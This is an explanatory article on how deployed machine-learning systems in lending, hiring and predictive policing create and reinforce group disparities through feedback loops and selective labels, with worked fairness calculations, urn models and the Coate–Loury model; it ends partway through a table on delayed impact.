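# How deployed machine-learning systems create and reinforce discrimination, and how the effect is measured

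## What discrimination and feedback mean for a deployed system

Algorithmic discrimination is discrimination between social groups that results from decisions based on a computer's output. Machine learning is a family of methods for finding patterns in past records and applying them to new cases. Banks, employers, police forces and welfare offices use it to estimate who will repay a loan, do well in a job or claim a benefit wrongly. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes one of the earliest prominent cases, COMPAS, a program that estimates for American courts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

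A feedback loop occurs when a system's decisions change the people or data that later become its input. For example, a refused applicant may stop applying. In predictive policing, the best-known case, police may record more crime in a district because a program sent them there. Whether a loop widens, narrows or preserves the gap between two groups depends on which part of the system the decisions affect.

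### One loan application

When someone applies for a loan, the lender records a few facts about them, called features, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. A statistical model fitted to the records of earlier borrowers uses these features to predict the probability that the applicant will repay. A decision rule then turns the probability into an answer. In its simplest form, as Baumann describes it, the rule applies one threshold to everybody, and the lender approves applicants above it and refuses the rest. Approved applicants repay or default over the following months or years, and the lender adds their features and outcomes to the records it will use to fit its next model.

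The model is the ML component, the part of the software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from a programmer's instructions. The threshold is usually not part of it, because someone at the lender chose it. The system's environment is everything outside it that interacts with it, including the loan officers who read the score, the applicants, the people who never apply, and the society they all live in. Writers on software quality have begun to count societal discrimination among the ways an ML component can affect that environment.

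The first weak point in this pipeline is that the lender cannot observe what it wants to know, the applicant's real capacity to repay. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) treats both the recorded features and the recorded outcome as imperfect stand-ins for that capacity, and a stand-in may be good for one group and poor for another. The second weak point is that the lender sees repayment only from people to whom it lent. Outcomes that are visible only for people who received a certain decision are called selective labels. If the lender refuses a hundred people who would all have repaid, its records will not show the mistake.

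### Disparity and discrimination

A disparity is a measured difference between social groups in a decision, an error rate or an outcome, whatever its cause. If a lender approves 75% of one group and 25% of another, that is a disparity whether it results from prejudice, a badly chosen feature or a real difference in income. Discrimination is a narrower term for a disparity that arises from treating groups differently, or from a rule that burdens one group without adequate justification.

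European law has a name for each half of that definition. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) covers discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, including in goods and services. It defines direct discrimination as treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of their origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive allows national courts to accept statistics as proof of indirect discrimination. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove there was none.

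A Finnish case shows direct discrimination in credit scoring on grounds other than ethnic origin. In July 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused to finance a man's online purchase of building materials. He had no record of missed payments, and the company did not look at his income. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the score was based on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, with points set by how common bad credit records were in each group. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a national tribunal ruled in 2018 that this was direct multiple discrimination, and backed its ban with a conditional fine of €100,000. The company lost even though men do default more often than women. Equinet also reported that the Finnish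 ombudsman who brought the case believed other lenders scored people in a similar way. The *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) by FIN-FSA, the country's financial supervisor, found that some lenders had still not checked their scoring criteria against equality law.

Deleting sex and language from the application form would not have ruled out discrimination, because other features often carry the same information. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects this approach, which it calls "fairness through unawareness", for that reason. The student lender Earnest used a model for refinancing loans that gave points partly according to the average default rate at the applicant's college. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that this variable, in use until September 2017, penalised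 Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest never tested its models for such effects. Earnest denied the allegations and paid to end the investigation (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025), so no court has ruled on whether the variable had a business justification.

American lawyers call indirect discrimination disparate impact, and its standing in US credit law is in dispute. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, removed the "effects test" from its lending regulation and stated that the underlying statute recognises no disparate-impact liability, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect on 21 July, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* described it as unclear whether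 courts would agree. Two non-profit organisations sued over the change in October, according to Rouzer's (2026) *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a statement from one of the groups representing them. The legal status of a disparity can therefore change while its size stays the same, which is a good reason to measure the disparity before arguing about whether it is lawful.

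### Three measures of fairness

The apparent size of a disparity depends on what one counts. Suppose 200 people from group A and 200 from group B apply to the lender. The model scores each applicant either 0.9, meaning a 90% chance of repayment, or 0.3. In group A, 150 people score 0.9 and 50 score 0.3. In group B, the numbers are reversed. The lender approves everyone who scores 0.9. Because these figures are invented, we can state how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender could not observe.

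| | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 | |
| Would repay if given a loan | 150 | 90 | |
| Approved | 150 | 50 | |
| Approved and repay | 135 | 45 | |
| **Selection rate:** approved, out of all applicants | 75% | 25% | No |
| **Opportunity:** approved, out of those who would repay | 90% | 50% | No |
| **Calibration:** repay, out of those scored 0.9 | 90% | 90% | Yes |
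| **Calibration:** would repay, out of those scored 0.3 | 30% | 30% | Yes |

Let D = 1 denote an approval and Y = 1 denote repayment. Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, require P(D = 1) to be the same in both groups. This measure is easy to compute because it needs no information about repayment. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing good risks in one group and choosing carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. It would also rule out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates.

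Hardt and colleagues propose equal opportunity as an alternative. It requires P(D = 1 | Y = 1) to be the same in both groups, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one. (A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default.) A perfect predictor always satisfies equal opportunity. The lender in the example does not, since it refuses half of the applicants in group B who would repay. To raise group B's approval rate among these applicants to 90% without changing decisions for group A, it would have to lend to 120 of the people who scored 0.3, and 84 of them would default.

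Calibration is a property of the score, before anyone applies a threshold. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) call a score calibrated if, within each group, a fraction v of the people who receive the score v turn out positive, which here means they repay. If this fails, the same score can correspond to different repayment rates in different groups, which gives a loan officer a reason to take group membership into account.

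The lender in the table has a calibrated score and large gaps on the other two measures, and better engineering would not necessarily remove them. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a calibrated score can have balanced errors only if the two groups have the same rate of positive outcomes or if prediction is perfect. By balanced errors they mean that repayers get the same average score in both groups, and that defaulters do too. A few lines of algebra show why. Let p be a group's repayment rate, y the average score of its repayers and x the average score of its defaulters. Calibrated scores average out to p over the whole group, so

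p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left-hand side is also the same, so p must be too. The only exception is y = 1, which forces x = 0, so every repayer scores 1, every defaulter scores 0, and the model makes no mistakes. In the table, p is 0.75 for group A and 0.45 for group B, and the average repayer scores 0.84 in group A and 0.60 in group B. The same conflict arose over COMPAS, where critics pointed to unbalanced errors, defenders pointed to calibration, and both described the program correctly.

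Even when scores are calibrated, approved applicants in different groups can repay at different rates. The rates are equal in the table only because every approved person there has the same score. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses statistics on FICO scores, the standard American credit scores, and finds that under the most accurate decision rule 91% of approved white applicants repay, compared with 79% of approved Black applicants. The approved Black applicants' scores are, on average, closer to the approval threshold. A rule that raises the repayment rate among approved applicants to 91% in both groups, and also equalises repayment rates among refused applicants, is less accurate, with 86.8% of its decisions correct instead of 88.2%.

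All of these measures use only the joint statistics of decision (or score), outcome and group. Hardt and colleagues proved that no test limited to those quantities can distinguish certain situations with different causes, even though most people would judge those situations differently. The measures also describe only one moment, so they don't show how the lender's approvals and refusals will affect next year's applicants.

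### Five places where a decision can feed back

Pagan and colleagues sorted feedback loops into five types, according to the part of the pipeline that a decision affects. They drew on dynamical systems theory, which engineers use to study thermostats and amplifiers, and checked their scheme against 24 papers on fairness in repeated decisions. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review on systems that suggest films, songs or products, uses the same five types.

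A system's decisions can affect who goes on to use it, which Pagan and colleagues call the sampling loop. Their example is a voice assistant that understands native speakers better than people with foreign accents. People with foreign accents stop using it, the company then collects recordings mainly from native speakers, and the next version understands foreign accents even less well. In lending, the equivalent is a group that is often refused loans and stops applying.

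A decision can also change the person it is about. A news service that keeps suggesting one kind of article may shift its readers' opinions, and granting or refusing a loan may alter a person's actual creditworthiness. This individual loop differs from a loop through recorded features, in which the person's data changes but the person does not necessarily change. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, but someone who never received a loan has no chance to change their score either way. Applicants may also change their data deliberately, for instance by opening several credit lines to improve their record without changing their ability to repay.

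A system's decisions can also change the outcome it predicts. A lender that considers an applicant risky may approve the loan at a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction can help cause the default it predicted. Researchers use the term performative prediction for any prediction that changes the distribution of what it predicts, and Pagan and colleagues point out that this can happen through any of the five routes. The outcome route forms a loop only if the lender uses the altered outcomes again, for example to fit its next model.

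Finally, decisions determine what enters the training data. This is the selective labels problem repeated over time. The lender makes loans, sees who repays, and refits its model only on data from those borrowers. If new cases entered the data regardless of the decision, refitting would not create this type of loop, however often it happened. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that Earnest did something similar but cruder by designing its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing approvals and refusals.

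All five feedback loops can operate in one lending business at once, and some have opposing effects. Pagan and colleagues showed this by simulating an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups, where a program decided whether to recommend an item. In the version with a sampling loop, one group was less interested in the item on average. Users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers joined in proportion to each group's current share of the platform. The less interested group shrank from 504 people to 89 over 10,000 steps. In the version with a loop through recorded features, the two groups began equally interested, but the program systematically underestimated one group's interest. Each new click corrected the record, and the underestimate had almost disappeared by 50,000 steps. In the version with a training-data loop, predictions became accurate quickly for the more interested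 group and only much later for the other.

They therefore conclude that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias. The simulation shows little more than that these outcomes are possible, because its results depend heavily on its assumptions. The underestimate disappeared because every new observation of the user was accurate, whereas a credit file that reflected a discriminatory interest rate would not correct the error. Still, the result shows that feedback does not always lead to escalation. Most of the simulated systems settled at a stable point, sometimes a very unequal one. Runaway feedback, in which a small initial difference keeps growing regardless of the true difference, is a special case.

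### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments about deployed systems often slide between three statements:

1. The system's outputs differ by group.
2. Using the system makes outcomes more unequal than they would have been without it.
3. That effect returns to the system as new input and grows.

The first claim is about a disparity. An outsider who has the decisions or scores and the group membership of the people concerned can check it without knowing how the model works. These data are enough to compare selection rates. Comparing error rates also requires outcomes, and selective labels make this difficult because nobody observed whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

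Testing the second claim requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the system, usually under the human procedure it replaced. The lender in the table approves 75% of group A and 25% of group B. If its loan officers used to approve 80% and 20% of the same people, the model has narrowed the gap, so the first claim is true of it but the second is false. The human procedure is not a neutral baseline either. According to the Attorney General, Earnest's underwriters could override the model until 2018 with no written policy on when to do so, and some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different answers. Comparing the years before and after a system was introduced gives weak evidence, because the applicants and the economy change too. Randomly assigning cases to the old and new procedures gives much stronger evidence, as does a natural experiment, in which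 a rule change or cut-off outside the researchers' control lets them compare similar cases.

The first claim concerns a system's outputs, while the second also concerns outcomes, which can be bad even when the outputs are equal or favorable. Equal loan approval rates may leave a group worse off if its refused members have nowhere else to borrow. A loan that ends in default can also harm the borrower more than a refusal would.

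The third claim requires the most evidence because it describes a process over time. Testing it takes observations from several rounds of decisions, evidence that earlier decisions changed later inputs, and evidence that the gap grew because of that change. A widening gap is not enough, because a recession that hits one group harder would produce the same curve without a feedback loop. A system can also do harm without a loop. If a lender never refits its model and applies it only to new applicants whom its past decisions have not affected, the model could add the same amount of inequality every year, which would make the second claim true and the third false. The most informative comparison is between a system that is retrained on the results of its own decisions and an otherwise identical one that is not. A lender could approximate this by approving a small random share of the applicants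 it would normally refuse and fitting a second model that includes their repayments, suitably weighted. If the gap between groups grew under the first model and held steady under the second, the loop through the training data would be the likely cause.

Studies of long-term fairness judge a decision rule over many rounds and on the population that those rounds have shaped. They address the third claim and parts of the second, but fairness audits seldom do. Baumann notes that many audits examine a model's outputs at a single point in time, which can settle only the first claim.

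## Models in which decisions determine what data is collected

Predictive policing can create a feedback loop because police find crime mainly where they patrol, and the crimes they find become training data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop mathematically. The work was prompted by Kristian Lum and William Isaac's simulation of drug policing in Oakland. Officers in the model have no prejudices and find crime at its true rate wherever they patrol, so any distortion must come from how police collect data.

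### An urn with two districts

The model has two districts, A and B, and one officer. An urn contains balls marked A or B, which stand for the crimes on record. Every morning the police draw a ball at random, put it back and send the officer to the district marked on it. The officer finds a crime with probability λA in district A or λB in district B. The police add another ball with that district's mark only if the officer finds a crime. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be in proportion to crime, so that a district with 30% of the crime gets 30% of the patrols.

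If the two crime rates are equal, each district should get half of the patrols. The share of A-balls settles over time, but at a random value. If the urn starts with a balls for A and b for B, the final share is drawn from the beta distribution Beta(a, b), whose average is a/(a + b). Starting with one ball each, every split is equally likely, and the first few finds largely decide the outcome. Starting with 60 and 40, A's final share is 60% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and a longer record with the same split would keep it even closer to 60%. So if past over-policing gave A 60% of the records, A will keep about 60% of the patrols although it has no more crime than B, and on average this disparity will not grow.

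It does grow when the crime rates differ. Let x be A's current share of the balls. An average day adds xλA balls for A and (1 − x)λB for B, so A's share of the new balls is

xλA / (xλA + (1 − x)λB).

Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. At x = 50%, A gets 47.6% of the new balls, which equals its true share of crime (10/21). Adding these balls lowers x, so the officer visits A less often and A's share of new balls falls further. When x reaches 47.6%, A gets only 45.2% of the new balls. A's share of new balls is below x for every x between 0 and 1, so x can settle only at 0 or 1. Ensign and colleagues show that it settles at 0 with probability 1, which means that all patrols eventually go to B even though it has only a tenth more crime.

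This theorem describes the urn's eventual composition, not how long the urn takes to reach it. The two counts grow like bank balances earning 10% and 11% interest. From an even start, B's count would have to grow to about 31 billion times its starting size before A's share fell to 10%. With rates of 10% and 30%, it would have to grow to only 27 times its starting size. For two districts with similar rates, the realistic danger over any human timescale is that the starting record persists, as it does with equal rates.

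Runaway feedback develops faster if old records expire, because the urn stays small and each new ball changes its proportions more. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn that lost 1% of its balls a day, using estimated drug-crime rates for two Oakland districts (3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day). Within 1,000 days, almost all patrols went to the district with the higher rate, although it had only 56.7% of the two districts' estimated drug crime.

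### When residents also report crime

Police also learn of crimes from victims and witnesses, who can call wherever the officer happens to be. Let w_r be the weight that the police give to these reports and w_d the weight they give to patrol finds, with w_r + w_d = 1. Assume that both kinds of record reflect the true crime rates. Reports then add balls for both districts every day, while patrol finds add balls only for the district visited. The average daily additions are

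- for A: λA(w_r + w_d·x)
- for B: λB(w_r + w_d·(1 − x)).

The urn stops drifting when A's share of these additions equals x. With equal weights and rates of 10% and 11%, that condition simplifies to x² − 22x + 10 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is 11 − √111, or 46.4%, where 47.6% would be proportionate. With rates of 10% and 30%, the condition is 2x² − 6x + 1 = 0, and A gets 17.7% of patrols instead of 25%. Other weights give the following long-run shares for A:

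| Weight on residents' reports | Rates 10% and 11% | Rates 10% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 17.7% |
| 100% (proportionate) | 47.6% | 25.0% |

Complete runaway therefore requires that all the data come from patrols. When crime rates are equal, giving reports any weight eventually brings the patrol split to 50–50, whatever the starting record. If the rates differ, reports only reduce the distortion, and the district with less crime still gets less than its share of patrols as long as patrol finds have any weight. Ensign and colleagues point out that the urn model comes close to the right answer when the rates are very far apart, but the error is small only in percentage points. With rates of 1% and 99% and equal weights on reports and patrol finds, A gets 0.5% of patrols, half of what it should.

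### Correcting the records

If the officer spends 90% of days in A, nine-tenths of the finds will come from A even when crime is equally common in B. Ensign and colleagues therefore propose discarding 90% of the finds from A and 10% of those from B. In general, the police keep a find with a probability equal to the other district's share of the urn. The average additions become

- for A: x · λA · (1 − x)
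- for B: (1 − x) · λB · x.

The factor x(1 − x) is common to both, so new balls arrive in the ratio λA to λB whatever the urn contains. Over 1,000 days with a crime rate of 10% in both districts, the officer would find crime about 90 times in A and 10 times in B, and the police would keep 9 of those finds from each district.

To avoid wasting 82 of 100 records, one can keep every find and divide each district's finds by the probability that the officer was there, so that 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 both come to 100. Survey statisticians have used this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since the 1950s. Its estimates are noisy because a single find in a rarely visited district counts for a lot. Neither discarding records nor reweighting them works if a district has no chance of a visit, because that district then produces no records.

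When the data includes residents' reports, the police can apply the discarding rule only to patrol finds. The additions are then λA and λB, each multiplied by w_r + w_d·x(1 − x), so their ratio is again the true one. Ensign and colleagues also raise the weight of reports from the district that the officer did not visit. That change alone would be enough, and combining the two overcorrects. With rates of 10% in A and 30% in B and equal weights, A would end up with about 30% of patrols instead of 25%.

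The correction only filters a program's input, so it needs no access to the program's internal workings. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol, a commercial system for predicting where crime will occur, in 300 simulated one-year runs. Without the filter, patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the true ratio. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around that ratio.

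### How closely the urn resembles patrol software

PredPol's forecasting formula comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and estimate the crime rate in each box at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

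where the sum runs over past crimes in the box and tᵢ is the time of each one. The background rate μ is high in boxes with a lot of crime over the past year. Each crime also raises the rate temporarily. The number θ is how many follow-on crimes one crime triggers on average, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. If θ were 0.2 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary would add 0.02 to the expected number of crimes per day at first and half as much a week later. The program re-estimated these quantities every morning from the latest 365 days of records. Like the urn, it used nothing about a place except the incidents on file there.

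However, it listed the 20 highest-scoring boxes for each shift rather than sending patrols in proportion to its estimates. A ranking can behave worse than the urn's lottery. If the officer always goes to the district with more balls and only patrol finds count, whichever district starts ahead stays ahead, even if it has less crime. Giving residents' reports equal weight helps only when the gap in crime rates is large. If A leads and the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, A gains 10 balls per 100 days while B gains 5.5, so B never catches up. B would need more than twice A's crime rate to overtake it. A strict ranking also leaves some places with no chance of a directed patrol, so the correction cannot work there.

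The urn also assumes that patrols do not deter crime, and Mohler and colleagues' formula leaves out police intervention. In one Los Angeles division, 4.7% of crimes fell inside the program's boxes on days when officers did not receive them and 3.9% on days when they did. That difference could be due to chance, but natural experiments on deployed systems give better evidence that patrols prevent some crimes. Deterrence counteracts runaway because a heavily patrolled district yields fewer finds per visit. For example, full-time patrolling might cut a district's crime by 20%, and part-time patrolling by proportionally less. In the patrol-only urn with rates of 10% and 11%, A would then end up with about 29% of patrols instead of none. With rates of 10% and 30%, B would still get all patrols unless full-time patrolling prevented more than two-thirds of crime.

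The model also simplifies by assuming that crime rates are constant. If crime rises in a district that the officer has stopped visiting, patrol data will not show it. The assumption that reports reflect true rates is also optimistic, because people in some areas call the police more readily than in others. If A and B have equal crime but residents of A report twice as large a fraction of it, A will look twice as dangerous as B, with or without a feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail in that case.

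How much these feedback loops matter for a real system depends on its data. In Los Angeles, PredPol targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Police mostly hear about these crimes from victims, whereas they find drug offences largely by looking for them. In *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) similarly note that the patrol program ResourceRouter relies on crimes that citizens mostly report, and that it does not select a box again for a set time after a visit. Two of them work for SoundThinking, which sells the program. They consider the Ensign correction tailored to systems trained on arrests. They also point out that features such as the location of liquor stores, which patrols do not generate, can still correlate with race, so a system can direct patrols unequally without any feedback loop.

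Police could also reasonably pursue a goal other than proportional patrols. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) calls an allocation fair if someone who commits a crime is equally likely to be caught in every district. If officers stop people at random, this requires patrols in proportion to population, regardless of crime. If officers can pick out offenders perfectly, the fair allocation depends on the number of crimes in each district, which the police must learn from censored data. For example, when five officers catch five offenders, the police know only that there were at least five.

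Elzayn and colleagues prove that a method guaranteed to find a fair allocation for every possible pattern of crime must at some point send a very large number of officers to each district in turn. This is unnecessary if daily crime counts follow a known type of distribution, such as the Poisson, which fitted Philadelphia's crime records well. A program can then use its best current estimates every day and still converge on a fair allocation. It avoids the error in the urn model because it accounts for how many officers it sent.

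### Selective labels in lending and hiring

Selective labels give a lender the same problem in a more one-sided form, because it sees whether the applicants it approved repay but not whether those it refused would have repaid. It therefore tends to correct approvals that were too lenient, but refusals that are too strict can continue forever, and will continue longest for groups that the original rule mostly refused.

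Many learning methods change a model only when it makes errors on its training data. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proved that such a method can keep a lender from ever reaching the best rule, even if that rule is a simple cut-off. If the lender starts out too strict and every loan it makes is repaid, the model makes no errors on its training data, so it never changes and the lender never approves anyone it used to refuse.

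In an example based on American credit-score data, a new bank needs at least 70% of its loans repaid. It first lends only to applicants with scores above a cut-off, then fits a model to their repayments. Initial cut-offs of 650 or higher led to practically useless lending rules, and collecting more data with the same cut-off did not help. The rules still satisfied demographic parity, meaning equal approval rates across groups, so an audit of approval rates alone would not have detected the problem.

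The remedy is exploration, which means giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval. If a bank approves one in 20 low-scoring applicants at random, it can count each of their outcomes 20 times to estimate what would have happened had it approved them all. This is the same reweighting as in the police correction. Kilbertus and colleagues show that this approach lets a lender get arbitrarily close to the best rule, as long as every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. The bank can still approve everyone it expects to repay and randomise only among the rest. Some of these loans will default, which hurts the borrower as well as the bank. The objection to exploration is stronger in criminal justice, where Kilbertus and colleagues reject releasing defendants by coin flip as unethical.

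Exploration can also be more selective than a lottery. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) used applications for professional jobs at a large American company to compare two programs for choosing whom to interview. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other ranked applicants by the upper end of the plausible range for that chance, so of two people with the same prediction, it ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher. Both programs updated their models as outcomes came in.

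| | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Highest prediction | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring program | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring program was somewhat less accurate than the standard one but did far better than the recruiters on both counts. It increased the Black and Hispanic share even without information on race or gender.

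The hiring rates for the two programs are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants who were never interviewed would have done. Li and colleagues inferred them from similar people who did get interviews, which works only if recruiters did not act on information missing from the data. The company randomly assigned applications to stricter and more lenient screeners, and the people chosen by the stricter ones did no better later, which supports this assumption. A harder problem is that "hired" partly reflects the company's own later judgements, so a program that predicts it well may reproduce any bias in them. The fall from 9.4% to 4.2% does not demonstrate a feedback loop, because the study did not compare the standard program with a copy that never updated.

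### Measuring fairness when outcomes are missing

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) is a commentary on new statistical methods for evaluating systems under selective labels. D'Amour observes that the data for judging a proposed system usually comes from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that measuring fairness only among accepted people can hide a gap between groups. Equal opportunity compares the approval rates of people who would repay. If a lender computes these rates only among its borrowers, whose outcomes it knows, the rate is 100% in both groups and the gap is always zero, because every borrower was approved. The lender in the earlier example, which approved 90% of good applicants in one group and 50% in the other, would therefore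 show no gap. A zero gap among accepted people also does not guarantee a zero gap overall for two other measures, which compare the groups' repayment rates and the accuracy of decisions about them.

The SELLF algorithm predicts the missing outcomes with a second model and limits the effect of that model's errors. When a lender estimates a group's repayment rate, the error equals the share of the group it refused times the average prediction error among those refused. If it refuses 60% of a group and underestimates their repayment rate by 10 points, the whole group's rate will look 6 points lower than it is. The lender cannot observe the prediction error among refused applicants, but it can estimate it from accepted applicants, weighted to resemble the refused ones, and add a safety margin. The margin shrinks as the lender accepts more people and grows as accepted and refused applicants become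 less alike. SELLF learns by trial and error, with penalties for a large estimated gap between groups and for accepting too narrow a range of people.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF in simulations of lending, bail and school admission that started from real data but used invented rules for how people change. In the lending test, a borrower's score rose by one point after repayment and fell by one after default. Three existing fairness algorithms, given only accepted applicants' outcomes, left equal-opportunity gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points, and an algorithm that maximised profit left a gap of 38. SELLF left a gap of 3, slightly better than the 5 left by a fairness algorithm given every applicant's outcome. But the lender earned less with SELLF, as its funds grew from 1,000 to 1,246, compared with 1,625 under the profit-maximising algorithm. In the school admission test, SELLF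 and the fairness algorithm given every outcome both left gaps of 12 points, missing the target of 5.

SELLF's guarantee holds only if every kind of person it refuses had some chance of acceptance at an earlier stage. A variant that always refused the least promising applicants still kept the lending gap to 5 points, but many real lenders use a fixed cut-off and never lend below it to learn who would repay. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies that case. In its simplest example, everyone would repay, but 90% of applicants have one value of a feature and 10% have the other. A lender that at first accepts only the 10% sees every loan repaid and becomes as confident as its model allows that this value indicates a good borrower. The model is so simple that raising the score for one value lowers the score for the other, so the lender keeps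 refusing the 90%, even though the same model would have accepted everyone if it had been trained on all the outcomes.

In their remedy, the lender specifies a range that must contain each refused applicant's true probability of repayment, then trains the next model against the worst case within those ranges. This requires no random approvals. The resulting model is guaranteed to stay within a limited distance of the one the lender would have reached with complete data, and the limit is tighter when the lender refuses fewer people or can justify narrower ranges. In a simulated lending test, the method came close to retraining with every outcome known. The guarantee is weakest when the lender knows nothing about the people it refuses, because it then has to set the range at 0 to 100%.

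## Models in which decisions change people's circumstances

In the models of the previous section, decisions mostly distort the records without changing the people they describe. A bank that refuses creditworthy applicants never learns of its mistake, but the applicants remain creditworthy. Decisions can also change what people learn, earn and owe. Better data collection would not remove the resulting feedback loop, because the data would accurately describe people whom earlier decisions had already changed.

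### Expectations that confirm themselves

Economists studied such loops long before employers used machine learning. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) modelled employers who choose workers for a better-paid job. The employers see which of two groups a worker belongs to and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker has the necessary skills. Workers decide whether to pay for training, knowing how employers treat people in their group. The two groups have the same ability and training costs.

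Some invented figures show how the model works. The better job is worth an extra 100 to a worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly between 0 and 100 across workers. On the test, 40% of trained workers get a clear pass and 60% get an unclear result. Of untrained workers, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. An employer gains 1 by promoting a trained worker and loses 3 by promoting an untrained one. The employer can therefore promote people with unclear results without an average loss only if at least 75% of them have trained, which is true when at least half of the whole group has trained.

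| | Employers expect more than half of the group to train | Employers expect less than half to train |
|---|---|---|
| Workers promoted | Clear passes and unclear results | Clear passes only |
| Chance of promotion if trained | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of promotion if untrained | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training to a worker | 80 | 40 |
| Share of the group that trains | 80% | 40% |
| Share of the group promoted | 84% | 16% |

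Both columns are equilibria because the workers' response in each confirms what the employers expected. If employers initially believe that 51% of group A and 49% of group B will train, then 80% of group A and 40% of group B actually do. The gap opens in a single step, after which it neither grows, as it would under runaway feedback, nor closes by itself.

The employers' belief about group B is also accurate. A program fitted to their personnel records would estimate that 40% of group B has the skills, and new data would keep confirming that estimate. No test of accuracy or calibration could show that 80% of group B would have trained if employers had treated them like group A.

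Affirmative action may or may not break the loop. Suppose a law requires employers to promote the same share of both groups, and group B is a tenth of the workforce. Employers might start to treat the groups alike, in which case 80% of each would train. But they might also keep promoting 84% of group A and reach 84% in group B by promoting three-quarters of the people who fail the test, along with everyone who does not. An untrained worker in group B then has an 80% chance of promotion. Training adds only 20 points to that chance, so only 20% of the group trains, half as many as before the law. (If group B were much larger, employers would find it cheaper to promote fewer people from group A.)

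Coate and Loury proved that affirmative action can have this effect even when the groups start out equal, so that employers end up correctly believing that one group is less productive. Carlin, Kidd and Pot designed a laboratory experiment around the model. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, they call the good outcome benign and the bad one patronising. The theory alone does not determine which outcome will occur. That depends on how the policy changes employers' beliefs.

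### When a loan lowers the borrower's credit score

In lending, the decision can change the applicant directly. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether rules that make today's decisions more equal also leave the disadvantaged group better off later. In their model, repaying a loan raises a person's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. They set the changes at +75 and −150 points, which are assumptions rather than measurements. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

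75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive only if p is greater than two-thirds. A loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying lowers their score by 15 points on average.

The bank has a different break-even point. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it profits only from applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Loans to people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying help the borrowers on average but cost the bank money.

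Imagine a disadvantaged group A with five equally large bands of applicants, whose chances of repaying are 90%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The bank accepts the safest applicants first. The group's average score, counting people who get no loan, then changes as follows:

| Acceptance rate | Chance of repaying in the last band accepted | Change in group A's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
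| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 60% | +9.0 |
| 80% | 40% | −3.0 |
| 100% | 20% | −24.0 |

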